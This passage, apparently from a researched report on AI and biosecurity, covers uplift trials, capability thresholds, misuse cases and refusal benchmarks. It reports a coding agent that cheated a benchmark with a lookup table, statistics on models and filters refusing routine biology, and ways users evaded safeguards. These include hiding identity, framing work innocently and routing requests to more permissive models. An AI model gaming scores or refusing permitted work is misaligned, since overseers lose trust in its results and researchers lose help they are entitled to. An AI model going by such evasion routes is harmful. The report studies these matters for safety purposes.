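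Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and they measured skill at predicting viral proteins, which is very different from the ability to cause harm. There is no accepted way to estimate that ability from prediction skill. The results show that someone can reverse the filter's effect, but they don't show how much danger the filter had prevented.

### Why filtering looks more durable in language models

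*Deep Ignorance* presents filtering as the most durable safeguard yet for open-weight models, while the protein study by Maiwald and colleagues concludes that it is not durable. They differ largely because *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with defences that fail after dozens or hundreds of training steps, whereas the protein study asked how much an attacker would have to pay to overcome it.

By a common rule of thumb, the number of calculations needed to train a model is about

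6 × parameters × tokens

For the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, that is 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million, or about 13 billion billion calculations. The largest protein model needed 14 to 24 billion billion calculations for full recovery. That is at least as much computing as the language model's whole test used, so a longer test might have overcome the language model's filtering too.

Protein models also differ from language models. Protein sequences are short strings in a standard format, and most of the relevant ones are already public. Someone can restore a protein model by continuing its original training on more of the same kind of data. Hazardous knowledge in text is scattered across papers that vary in quality and assume other knowledge, so assembling good training material requires someone who already understands the subject. Maiwald and colleagues left this effort out of their estimate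 of an attacker's costs, and they acknowledge that it may matter more outside protein models.

Size also favours language models, since the leading open-weight ones are far larger than any protein model in the study. But a chatbot can look up information missing from its training data. Filtering therefore probably protects a large language model better than a small protein model against retraining, but less well against someone who gives it the missing papers.

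### Can a restricted tool stay restricted?

If filtering is a weak safeguard for design models, a developer can use managed access, which means keeping the weights private and letting only approved users use the model. This prevents people from modifying the model, but it works as a safeguard only if they cannot easily build their own.

The Institute and SecureBio tested that assumption in *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026). They gave AI coding agents a description of a published biological tool, the data to train it on, and 12 hours with a single modest chip. The agents had no internet access, and some got the whole paper on the tool while others got only its abstract. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool on one main function, as a percentage of the original's score.

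| Tool | Function tested | Agents' average scores with the full paper | Average cost of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial tool with unpublished code | Proposing valid drug-like molecules | 99–101% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | Finding a sequence to fit a given protein shape | 77–110% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Generating new protein shapes | No clear success | $31.24 |

For comparison, an earlier effort to rebuild AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure model behind part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, took dozens of academics.

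The scores somewhat overstate the agents' ability. A score above 100% means the agent optimised for that one measure, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues do not consider any of these tools better than the original. The first row sets a low bar, because almost any competent attempt could produce valid molecules. Some agents had probably seen ProteinMPNN's code in training, since an automated check found signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts.

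None of the agents succeeded with RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the tools. One cheated its way to a high score by returning known protein structures from a lookup table. Another reached 60% of the original tool's score, but its proteins almost entirely lacked a structural feature that most natural proteins have. The time limit may partly explain this, because the tool's own published code scored zero when the researchers ran it for 12 hours on the same chip.

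Withholding details made surprisingly little difference. Average scores for ProteinMPNN were 84.5% with the abstract alone and 92.2% with the full paper, and scores for the commercial tool hardly changed. A developer who publishes a summary and keeps the code private may lose the benefits of openness and gain little security.

The companies that make coding agents also cannot close the gap by themselves. Claude Fable 5 refused the task, so the researchers could not test it. But two of the four agents tested, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, have open weights, and Kimi averaged 92% on ProteinMPNN when given the full paper.

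Managed access still has some value because it keeps a complex tool out of most people's hands for now and lets the developer see who is using the original. The AI Security Institute expects agents to get better at rebuilding such tools (*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026), so a developer who restricts a tool today should probably expect only a delay of uncertain length.

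The agents in *ReproBAIT* did not have to find or produce any data, which may be the harder problem. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The archive of protein structures it was trained on took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to build. If dangerous abilities are limited mainly by data, governments and funders could do more by controlling the most sensitive new datasets than developers can by guarding code.

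The protein study partly supports this, since its models mostly failed to make up for a missing family of viruses by learning from others. In 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed requiring researchers to prove their identity and get approval before using the most concerning new datasets. This could cover only data not yet published, and it would put a new burden on researchers who are used to sharing their results.

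## How much help AI gives a would-be attacker

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other resources available to them. Bypassing a model's refusal matters only to the extent that the answers provide uplift.

Researchers often express uplift as a ratio:

uplift = share who succeed with the model ÷ share who succeed without it

Uplift can be measured as the success rate of people who use the model divided by the success rate of people who don't. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and 2 means it doubled the success rate. The ratio doesn't show how likely success is, since a doubled success rate can still be very low. It also depends on which tools the people without the model may use. Anthropic compares its models with the tools available in 2023, so its assessments count help that people can now get from many other models. A model can therefore give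 a lot of uplift on this measure while adding little risk beyond what other models already pose.

### What knowledge tests leave out

Much of the evidence about AI and biology comes from question sets, which are easy to run and repeat on each new model. The AI Security Institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. People with PhDs in relevant subjects scored 38% on the biology set. Models overtook them in early 2024 and by December 2025 reached up to 1.6 times their score, or about 61%.

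The Institute also tested more practical help with laboratory work. The best models were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting experiments, and since late 2024 some have written experimental procedures accurate enough to work in the laboratory. But models still struggled to complete a multi-step genetic design task from start to finish. The Institute concluded that some of the barriers that limit risky research to specialists are eroding. It also studies how using a model affects people's success in laboratory work, and in December 2025 it hoped to publish more of those results.

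These scores measure what a model can do when an expert writes the question. A beginner may not know what to ask, may leave out an important detail, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. METR (2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That result did not show whether a novice could use o3 to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

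In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices who could use models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available. Better training in how to use a model, or an AI agent that needs less direction, might narrow that gap. But nobody in this study had to handle living cells, and getting the right answers is only part of carrying out an experiment.

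### Planning exercises

In a planning exercise, people write out how they would carry out a whole project, and experts grade the plans. This tests whether a model helps someone combine many pieces of information, and it is much safer than letting people attempt the project.

RAND and OpenAI published early studies of this sort of help in 2024. RAND had teams plan a biological attack with or without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. (A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large.) In OpenAI's study, people with access to GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers about creating biological threats, but this difference was not significant either. Both results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models tested were far weaker than today's.

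Such studies remained uncommon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. The six without a listed trial included OpenAI, whose 2024 study had tested a much older model. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

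In April 2026 Anthropic reported a more demanding exercise with Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult virology task that scientists had already published. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the work fail.

| Help used | Plans | Average critical errors, out of 18 |
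|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

People using Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete plan, and the best plan had two critical errors. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical errors per plan would be a notable result.

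The groups are too small to rank models that are close in ability. The group using Opus 4.6 did worse than the one using the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, or perhaps by chance. The agent's plans were about as good as those of PhD biologists working with the same model, which suggests these biologists added little on this task. Anthropic acknowledges that this particular task is hard for experts. Even a perfect plan would leave a lot of skilled work to do.

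### The laboratory trial of 2025

The most direct way to measure uplift is to put novices in a laboratory and see what they can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

The team recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have differed on average only in their access to the models. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand.

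Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which were harmless stand-ins for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals, safety training and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so the trial tested roughly how much help someone might get after getting past them. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

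The team's main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, those who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

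The P value is the chance of seeing a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. The models did not significantly help people complete the core tasks, and no single task showed a significant difference across all participants.

The models showed signs of helping people grow cells. People with access to models succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. The significant result in the bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks because it excludes people who dropped out or missed sessions, and the models may have influenced who stayed. It is also one of several comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one would look significant by chance alone.

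The group with AI models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Someone who is ahead at one step tends to be ahead at the next, so this is weaker evidence than the same result across 22 independent tests. In a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that the AI models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

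### Why the trial does not show zero uplift

Only nine of the 153 people completed the core tasks, so just one more success in the group with models, for a total of five, would have made the two groups' completion rates almost identical.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio on the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's success rate by about three-quarters, having no effect, or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

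Given five successes in the internet group, the group with models would have needed 13 to bring the P value below 0.05. That is a success rate of 16.9% against 6.6%, about 2.6 times as high. Any smaller advantage would have been reported as "no significant difference".

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with AI models to finish the core tasks. They chose the number of participants to give the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. The tasks proved much harder than expected. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

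The team combined all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which used data from every task to inform the estimate for each one and accounted for differences in ability between participants. It estimated that access to AI models raises success 1.42-fold on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the true figure is above 1.

That result is probably the best single summary of the trial, though the team chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It suggests that mid-2025 models helped modestly and makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely. It does not apply to later models, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst case.

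The setting was also artificial. Participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they also couldn't study at home, ask an expert or keep going after eight weeks, as someone determined to cause harm could.

Subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. They overestimated how well both groups would do and how much the models would help.

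Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that the forecasters would associate fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller figure makes sense if novices succeeding in the laboratory account for only part of that risk. The estimate is still a judgement, since nobody has data connecting the results of such trials to real outbreaks.

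### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

Sceptics can point out that models made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks, but perhaps 1.4 times as successful in a laboratory. The obvious explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which models convey badly in text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which would make sense if beginners most need to watch somebody do the work.

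Other results from the trial fit this view. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models, who could judge from experience, came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them increasingly believed models would have helped.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that an attacker's lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard. They and their co-authors at SecureBio have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial partly supports them. Its designers expected growing cells to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. Because those people did so without AI, the result shows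 that tacit knowledge can be easier to acquire than experts think, but not that AI models make it easier still.

A stronger reply comes from looking at why people failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examines the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. It focuses on the DNA task, which begins with choices that a person can make entirely on a computer.

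Of the 77 people with access to AI models, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones, according to the original analysis. Only 12 people completed the task. That looks like a success rate of 21% (12 of 56) for the hands-on part, and suggests that clumsy laboratory work was the main problem.

The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several items, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method, so they would have failed however good their technique was. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

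If the same share of all 60 had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work. But much of what looked like a lack of skill was a wrong decision, and the models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the older models handled poorly written questions much worse.

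This weakens the sceptics' case but does not overturn it. Better advice removes one cause of failure, but 17 of the 29 people who had chosen correctly still failed, and novices might not have followed better advice. Only another laboratory trial could settle whether they would, and nobody seems to have published one of similar size with 2026 models. For now, the 2025 trial is good evidence about the models it tested, but current models probably help more, by an unknown amount.

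### The thresholds developers use

Developers can't wait for a perfect trial before each release, so they set capability thresholds in advance and judge whether a new model has reached them. The thresholds help determine which safeguards the model needs. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known weapons and one for help with new ones.

A model reaches Anthropic's first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns more capable attackers, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, and weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

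OpenAI's High level is close to CB-1, since it also concerns meaningful help for novices with known threats. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a further level, Critical, for a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It is the nearest equivalent to CB-2, although it also covers a model that could complete the whole process without human help. The two companies' levels are broadly comparable, but each company decides what counts as "meaningful" or "significant".

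In Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, more than a dozen experts questioned the model about scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights that few experts in the world could supply). A median rating of 2 or more would be a meaningful sign of CB-1 abilities. For CB-2, the company looked for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three.

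The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved experts meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. The experts found the model very good at pulling together published research, but it tended to suggest complicated approaches over simple ones and to build on a user's bad idea instead of challenging it. Several thought it helped most in areas the user knew least about, though one pointed out that people are also worst at spotting errors outside their own field.

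Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, in September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company had found only modest differences between the two models, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either.

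CB-2 originally covered a model that could "significantly help" capable attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met this definition, read literally, because they made people more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording. Later that year, it called its judgement on CB-2 for Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. The Next Web reported that by August the threshold had become a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

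There is a reasonable case for the change, since a threshold that covers any useful research assistant cannot single out the models that need stronger safeguards. Anthropic had also announced that it intended to make the change before it published the Mythos 5 assessment. But its own description of Mythos 5 would be hard to distinguish from a description of a model that had crossed the old threshold. Mowshowitz worries that the new definition covers only replacing experts and omits other ways in which a model might help someone create a new weapon. He also argues that companies should honour thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because a commitment that companies abandon under pressure offers little protection.

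### Would the tests catch a sudden change?

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again had people use the model to work on demanding research scenarios and asked experts to grade their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants thought that without it they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

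The model was therefore saving people far more time, but experts did not yet think its plans would work. Mowshowitz agrees that it probably falls short of CB-2, but he has doubts about the next large improvement. The scores rise a little with each release, Anthropic decides each time that they are not high enough, and he wants to know what score would have been high enough. He expects that one day somebody will find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

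A simple calculation shows why he could be right. Suppose a plan has 18 points at which a critical error could occur, as in the exercise with Mythos Preview, and that errors are equally likely at each point and independent. If the average plan has *e* errors, the chance that a plan has none is

(1 − e/18)¹⁸

With an average of 6.6 errors, the chance of a plan without critical errors is about 0.03%. At 4.3 errors, the average for people using Mythos Preview, it is about 0.7%. At 1.8, the level that Anthropic would have considered notable, it is 15%. A fall from 4.3 to 1.8 would therefore make such a plan about 20 times as likely, even though it would look like steady progress on the test.

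Real errors are not independent, and an error-free plan is still a long way from a weapon. People can also notice mistakes and correct them, so a plan with two errors may be more useful than the calculation implies. But in any project where every step has to work, success can stay rare through several generations of models and then become much more common after an improvement no bigger than the previous ones.

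Small samples make such a change harder to detect. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could help biologists construct a catastrophic scenario by having ten people write plans. Graders judged that none of the plans both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. If the true rate of such plans were 10%, ten participants would still produce none about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A threshold that depends on a rare success therefore requires either many more participants or a measure of how close the failed plans came to succeeding.

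Laboratory trials are slow and expensive. The 2025 trial ended in August, and its results came out the following February, after developers had released newer models. Anthropic is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill, which should improve its estimates. But for the newest model, developers will usually have to rely on question sets, planning exercises and expert opinion, because the laboratory evidence will be at least one generation behind.

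## Telling legitimate biology from misuse

A vaccine researcher and a scientist in a weapons programme can send a model identically worded requests for help analysing how a virus affects its host, and both may describe the work as medical research. A model or classifier that receives only the text has no basis for helping one and refusing the other, however good it is at biology.

Probability theory makes the difficulty exact. Before reading a request, a developer has some estimate, perhaps a very rough one, of the odds that the sender means harm. Reading the request should change those odds as follows:

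odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance that a harmful user would write this ÷ chance that a legitimate user would)

If harmful users are ten times as likely as legitimate users to write a request, receiving it multiplies the odds that the user is harmful by ten. If both are equally likely to write it, the odds stay the same and the developer learns nothing about intent. A better classifier can't help in that case because the text doesn't contain the missing information. The developer needs other evidence, such as who the user is, who pays for the work, or what requests came from the same account last month.

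The developer still has to answer or refuse. Let *p* be the chance that the sender means harm, *H* the damage that answering such a person would do on average, and *B* the benefit of answering a legitimate user. Refusing is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

If one sender in 100,000 means harm, refusing makes sense only when the average damage from helping a malicious sender is about 100,000 times the average benefit of helping a legitimate one. That could be true of a few pandemic-related topics, but it is surely false of most biology. Nobody has good estimates of the share of senders who mean harm or the damage they would do, so developers who agree about the science can still disagree about which requests to refuse.

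### Why open malice suggests an amateur

A user who says they want to hurt people is easy to refuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's models, argues that users who are this open are often not very sophisticated. Capable groups know that AI companies look for misuse, and they can easily describe a project as a search for treatments. A safeguard that relies on stated intent will therefore catch careless amateurs but miss state programmes. Catching amateurs is still useful, because they are the people the earlier biology safeguards were meant to stop.

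Users may also be sincere but wrong about what their work is for. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after promotion into an inner circle. Before then, one of those researchers could have truthfully told a chatbot that they meant no harm, so even a perfect lie detector would not have flagged them.

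### Five cases from September 2026

Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biology cases. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries. None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models.

| Help the user sought | What the safeguards did | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous | Blocked the requests | Banned the accounts and told governments and other AI companies |
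| Planning experiments, analysing data and writing up work on a dangerous animal virus | Confined the user to weak models | Banned the user |
| Drafting a grant application on another family of viruses | Let it through on Opus 5, a capable model | Banned the user |
| Building a collection of natural toxins and software to design related molecules, with a stated medical aim | Let most of it through | Banned the account for use from a region the company does not serve |
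| Redesigning toxins on a computer and writing progress reports | Let most of it through | Banned the account on the same ground |

The users got round the company's controls in a few ways: all five hid who or where they were, some described their work in innocent terms, and in the first case the service that the researchers used turned to a more permissive model. It is hard to tell whether an innocent description is deceptive, though, because an honest scientist developing painkillers would describe the work the same way.

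In the two toxin cases, the classifier worked as designed. Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, while these users were specialists studying new compounds. The company concludes that in highly technical areas a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because it cannot reliably identify the user's intent.

Opus 5 drafted the whole grant application on the second virus family in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental plan. That is substantial help, and it would be just as valuable to a scientist with no connection to weapons.

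### Weapons research or ordinary science?

Anthropic describes the people in all five cases as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. Some of the coverage was less careful. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), included the word "possible", but Engadget's omitted it.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that the published information cannot establish whether or how the research was related to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens involved already circulate somewhere and threaten public health, so he does not find it suspicious that people study them. He also does not treat a military institute's involvement as proof of a link to weapons work, since the US military sponsors research on infectious diseases that could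 affect its troops. To judge a case, he would want to know the researcher's publication record, the institution's affiliations, the funding source, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

The evasion is harder to interpret. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but he thinks the scientists may simply have wanted the best tools for their careers. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity similarly told Gounder that the cases fit legitimate researchers trying to get the help their American and European colleagues already have. In one of the toxin cases, the user asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague, which could have been to hide work on a weapon or to protect unpublished results.

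Anthropic's stronger evidence is the combination of signals. In the first case, the application described the research as civilian but placed it at a military institute, and the service behind the request was built to avoid the company's controls. None of these facts alone would justify much suspicion, but together they were a sensible reason to investigate. Investigating requires much less evidence than showing that somebody was building a weapon.

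The account comes entirely from Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check the conversations or the company's judgement that the work was concerning. Anthropic chose the five cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such use is. In a separate search, it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science and some had notable dual-use potential, but it did not give a number for either group. Anthropic also uses the cases to argue for trusted access programmes, which it was already building. These limits don't make the account false, and according to Anthropic no other company has published anything like it.

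### When a block moves the user elsewhere

Because a blocked user can switch to another model, the protection that a block gives is roughly

help the blocked model would have given − help the user gets elsewhere

In the animal virus case, this worked in the defender's favour. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers on the stronger models kept the work on Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. The company estimates that these gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model would have given. That estimate is Anthropic's own, although it fits what is known about the two models. Because the researcher stayed on its platform, the company could also see what was happening.

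In the first case, the researchers were using a commercial service that gave them access to several models, and its operator routed sensitive requests to a competitor's model whenever Claude would refuse. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not name the competitor or reveal whether its model answered. If that model answered as well as Claude would have, the block protected nobody and left Anthropic unable to see the work.

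Anthropic also closed the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. Claude later gave editorial help with documents from the same virus research, which by then had moved beyond a funding proposal. A ban therefore only interrupts someone with money and patience, and its main value may be that the company can warn others.

A developer that is too strict can also make things slightly worse. If it blocks far more than its rivals do, legitimate scientists leave too, and a commercial market grows to serve them. Anthropic found that the operator in the first case treated researchers who disliked the classifiers as important customers. Most of them may have been doing ordinary biology, but their demand helped pay for a service that a weapons programme could also use.

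### What over-refusal costs

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that blocked requests go to Opus 5, a less capable model, so users still get an answer. The company expected many false alarms but accepted them because the alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

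As a safety margin, the classifier blocks some requests that are very probably harmless. In August 2026 the company narrowed this margin by rewriting the classifier's rules to describe exempt harmless uses in more detail, with advice from internal and external experts.

The resulting 85% fall in blocked biology requests mostly helps people with everyday questions, such as patients trying to understand a lab result. The figure comes from the company's own tests and is measured against a baseline where nearly everything was blocked. Professional biologists gained much less, because dual-use requests still go to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

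A wrong refusal costs more when a model is working as an agent, because one refusal can stop a long task. Suppose that an analysis has 50 steps and that each has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm. The chance of at least one interruption is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

A safeguard that users hardly notice in a short conversation would then interrupt about two in five long analyses. Constantin reported that while Anthropic was adjusting Fable 5's safeguards, some users' sessions stopped mid-task after harmless requests.

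Researchers have complained for some time that AI safeguards hinder legitimate biology. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of the biotechnology group American Wetware, who said in May 2026 of using frontier AI for bioengineering that "my daily experience is one of frustration". Boyle helped write the benchmark, so he is not a neutral source. But OpenAI also acknowledges, in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some people doing beneficial work.

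Nobody seems to have measured how often false refusals lead to abandoned experiments or delayed treatments. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 leading models on biological research requests, observes that AI companies now compete on low false-refusal rates, but that their claims about scientific work rest on no shared evidence. It also leaves open whether cautious filters prevent meaningful uplift or mainly hinder legitimate research.

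### Testing both kinds of error together

A useful test of refusals has to include legitimate work as well as harmful requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) is one such test for AI agents. Fourteen subject experts wrote 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard that takes technical analysis to find. One routine task resembles work on antivenoms and mentions a toxin because antivenoms have to bind to one.

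The team tested 16 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that lets it use files and tools. Each configuration attempted every task three times, for a total of 5,136 runs, of which the team could score 4,627. Across configurations, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones.

The two ranges overlap almost completely, which is less informative than it sounds. One configuration might refuse 60% of hazardous tasks and 10% of routine ones while another did the reverse, and the ranges would still overlap. To find out whether a configuration can tell the two apart, one has to compare its own two rates:

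discrimination = share of hazardous tasks refused − share of routine tasks refused

A perfect safeguard scores 1, and one that refuses at random scores about 0. Nearly every configuration scored below 0, because it refused routine work more often than concealed hazards.

Anthropic's Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both the routine and the hazardous tasks. If one configuration produced both top rates, it refused about 45 of the 61 routine tasks and 29 of the 46 hazardous ones. Hazardous tasks would then make up 39% of its refusals, slightly less than the 43% expected if it had refused tasks at random.

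Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (*r* = 0.91). They differed mainly in strictness and hardly at all in how well they recognised danger. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the safeguards respond to the vocabulary of a request more than to the biology behind it. Most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model began to reason, which supports that inference. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

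The gap between refusals of routine and hazardous requests also widened as the work required stricter laboratory containment, at least up to the third of the four standard biosafety levels. Scientists who study serious diseases are therefore the most likely to be mistakenly refused.

The comparison is deliberately difficult for filters. The routine tasks were full of alarming words, and the experts wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid the most obvious of those words. The results therefore suggest how filters would perform against a sophisticated user, who would presumably also word requests carefully, but they do not show how filters perform on everyday requests. The 16 configurations also cover only ten models from four companies, all of which have since released newer models.

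Refusing a routine task is not automatically a mistake. Wintermute and colleagues do not present these tasks as perfectly safe. They compare models with scientific journals, which had already accepted the research behind the tasks. A model that refuses is therefore applying a stricter standard than peer review does, which some developers may want.

### Can better reasoning separate the two?

The obvious remedy is to have a capable model assess the biology before anything blocks the request. In a second version of the test, the team told the agent that the task might raise a biosecurity concern and asked it to accept or refuse and give a reason. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13% when they were simply asked to do the work.

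That is a small gain, and it came with more refusals. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of routine tasks, compared with the 4% reported when it was asked to do the work. Being asked to judge the tasks may have made the model suspicious. Filters had also blocked so many tasks that only a small sample remained for the agents to judge, and Wintermute and colleagues call these results preliminary. They still expect screening to rely less on words and more on reasoning about biology.

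*BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind SecureBio's graded set of biology questions, cites OR-Bench, a general test of 32 language models, which found that models that block more harmful requests also tend to reject more harmless ones. But it also cites FalseReject, which found that training models to reason in a structured way could reduce over-refusal without making them less safe, so the trade-off is not fixed. *RefusalBench* should help measure progress because its matched requests change only the biological target and its official risk class, so differences in wording can't explain differences in refusal.

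Such improvement can reduce mistakes about what a request involves, but it cannot establish why somebody is making it. An agent that correctly recognises a dangerous protein still cannot tell from that whether the user wants to neutralise it.

### Verified access

When the text of a request doesn't show who is asking, a developer can check, an approach called verified access. The checks should lower the share of harmful users among those approved (*p* in the earlier formula), and refusing everyone else does less harm because legitimate researchers can get answers by being verified. If vetting cut that share from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million, the damage from an answer would have to be 100 times larger to justify refusing an approved user.

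Verification lowers *p* but probably raises *H*. People who pass the checks are mostly trained scientists with laboratories, so any who mean harm can do more with a good answer than a novice could.

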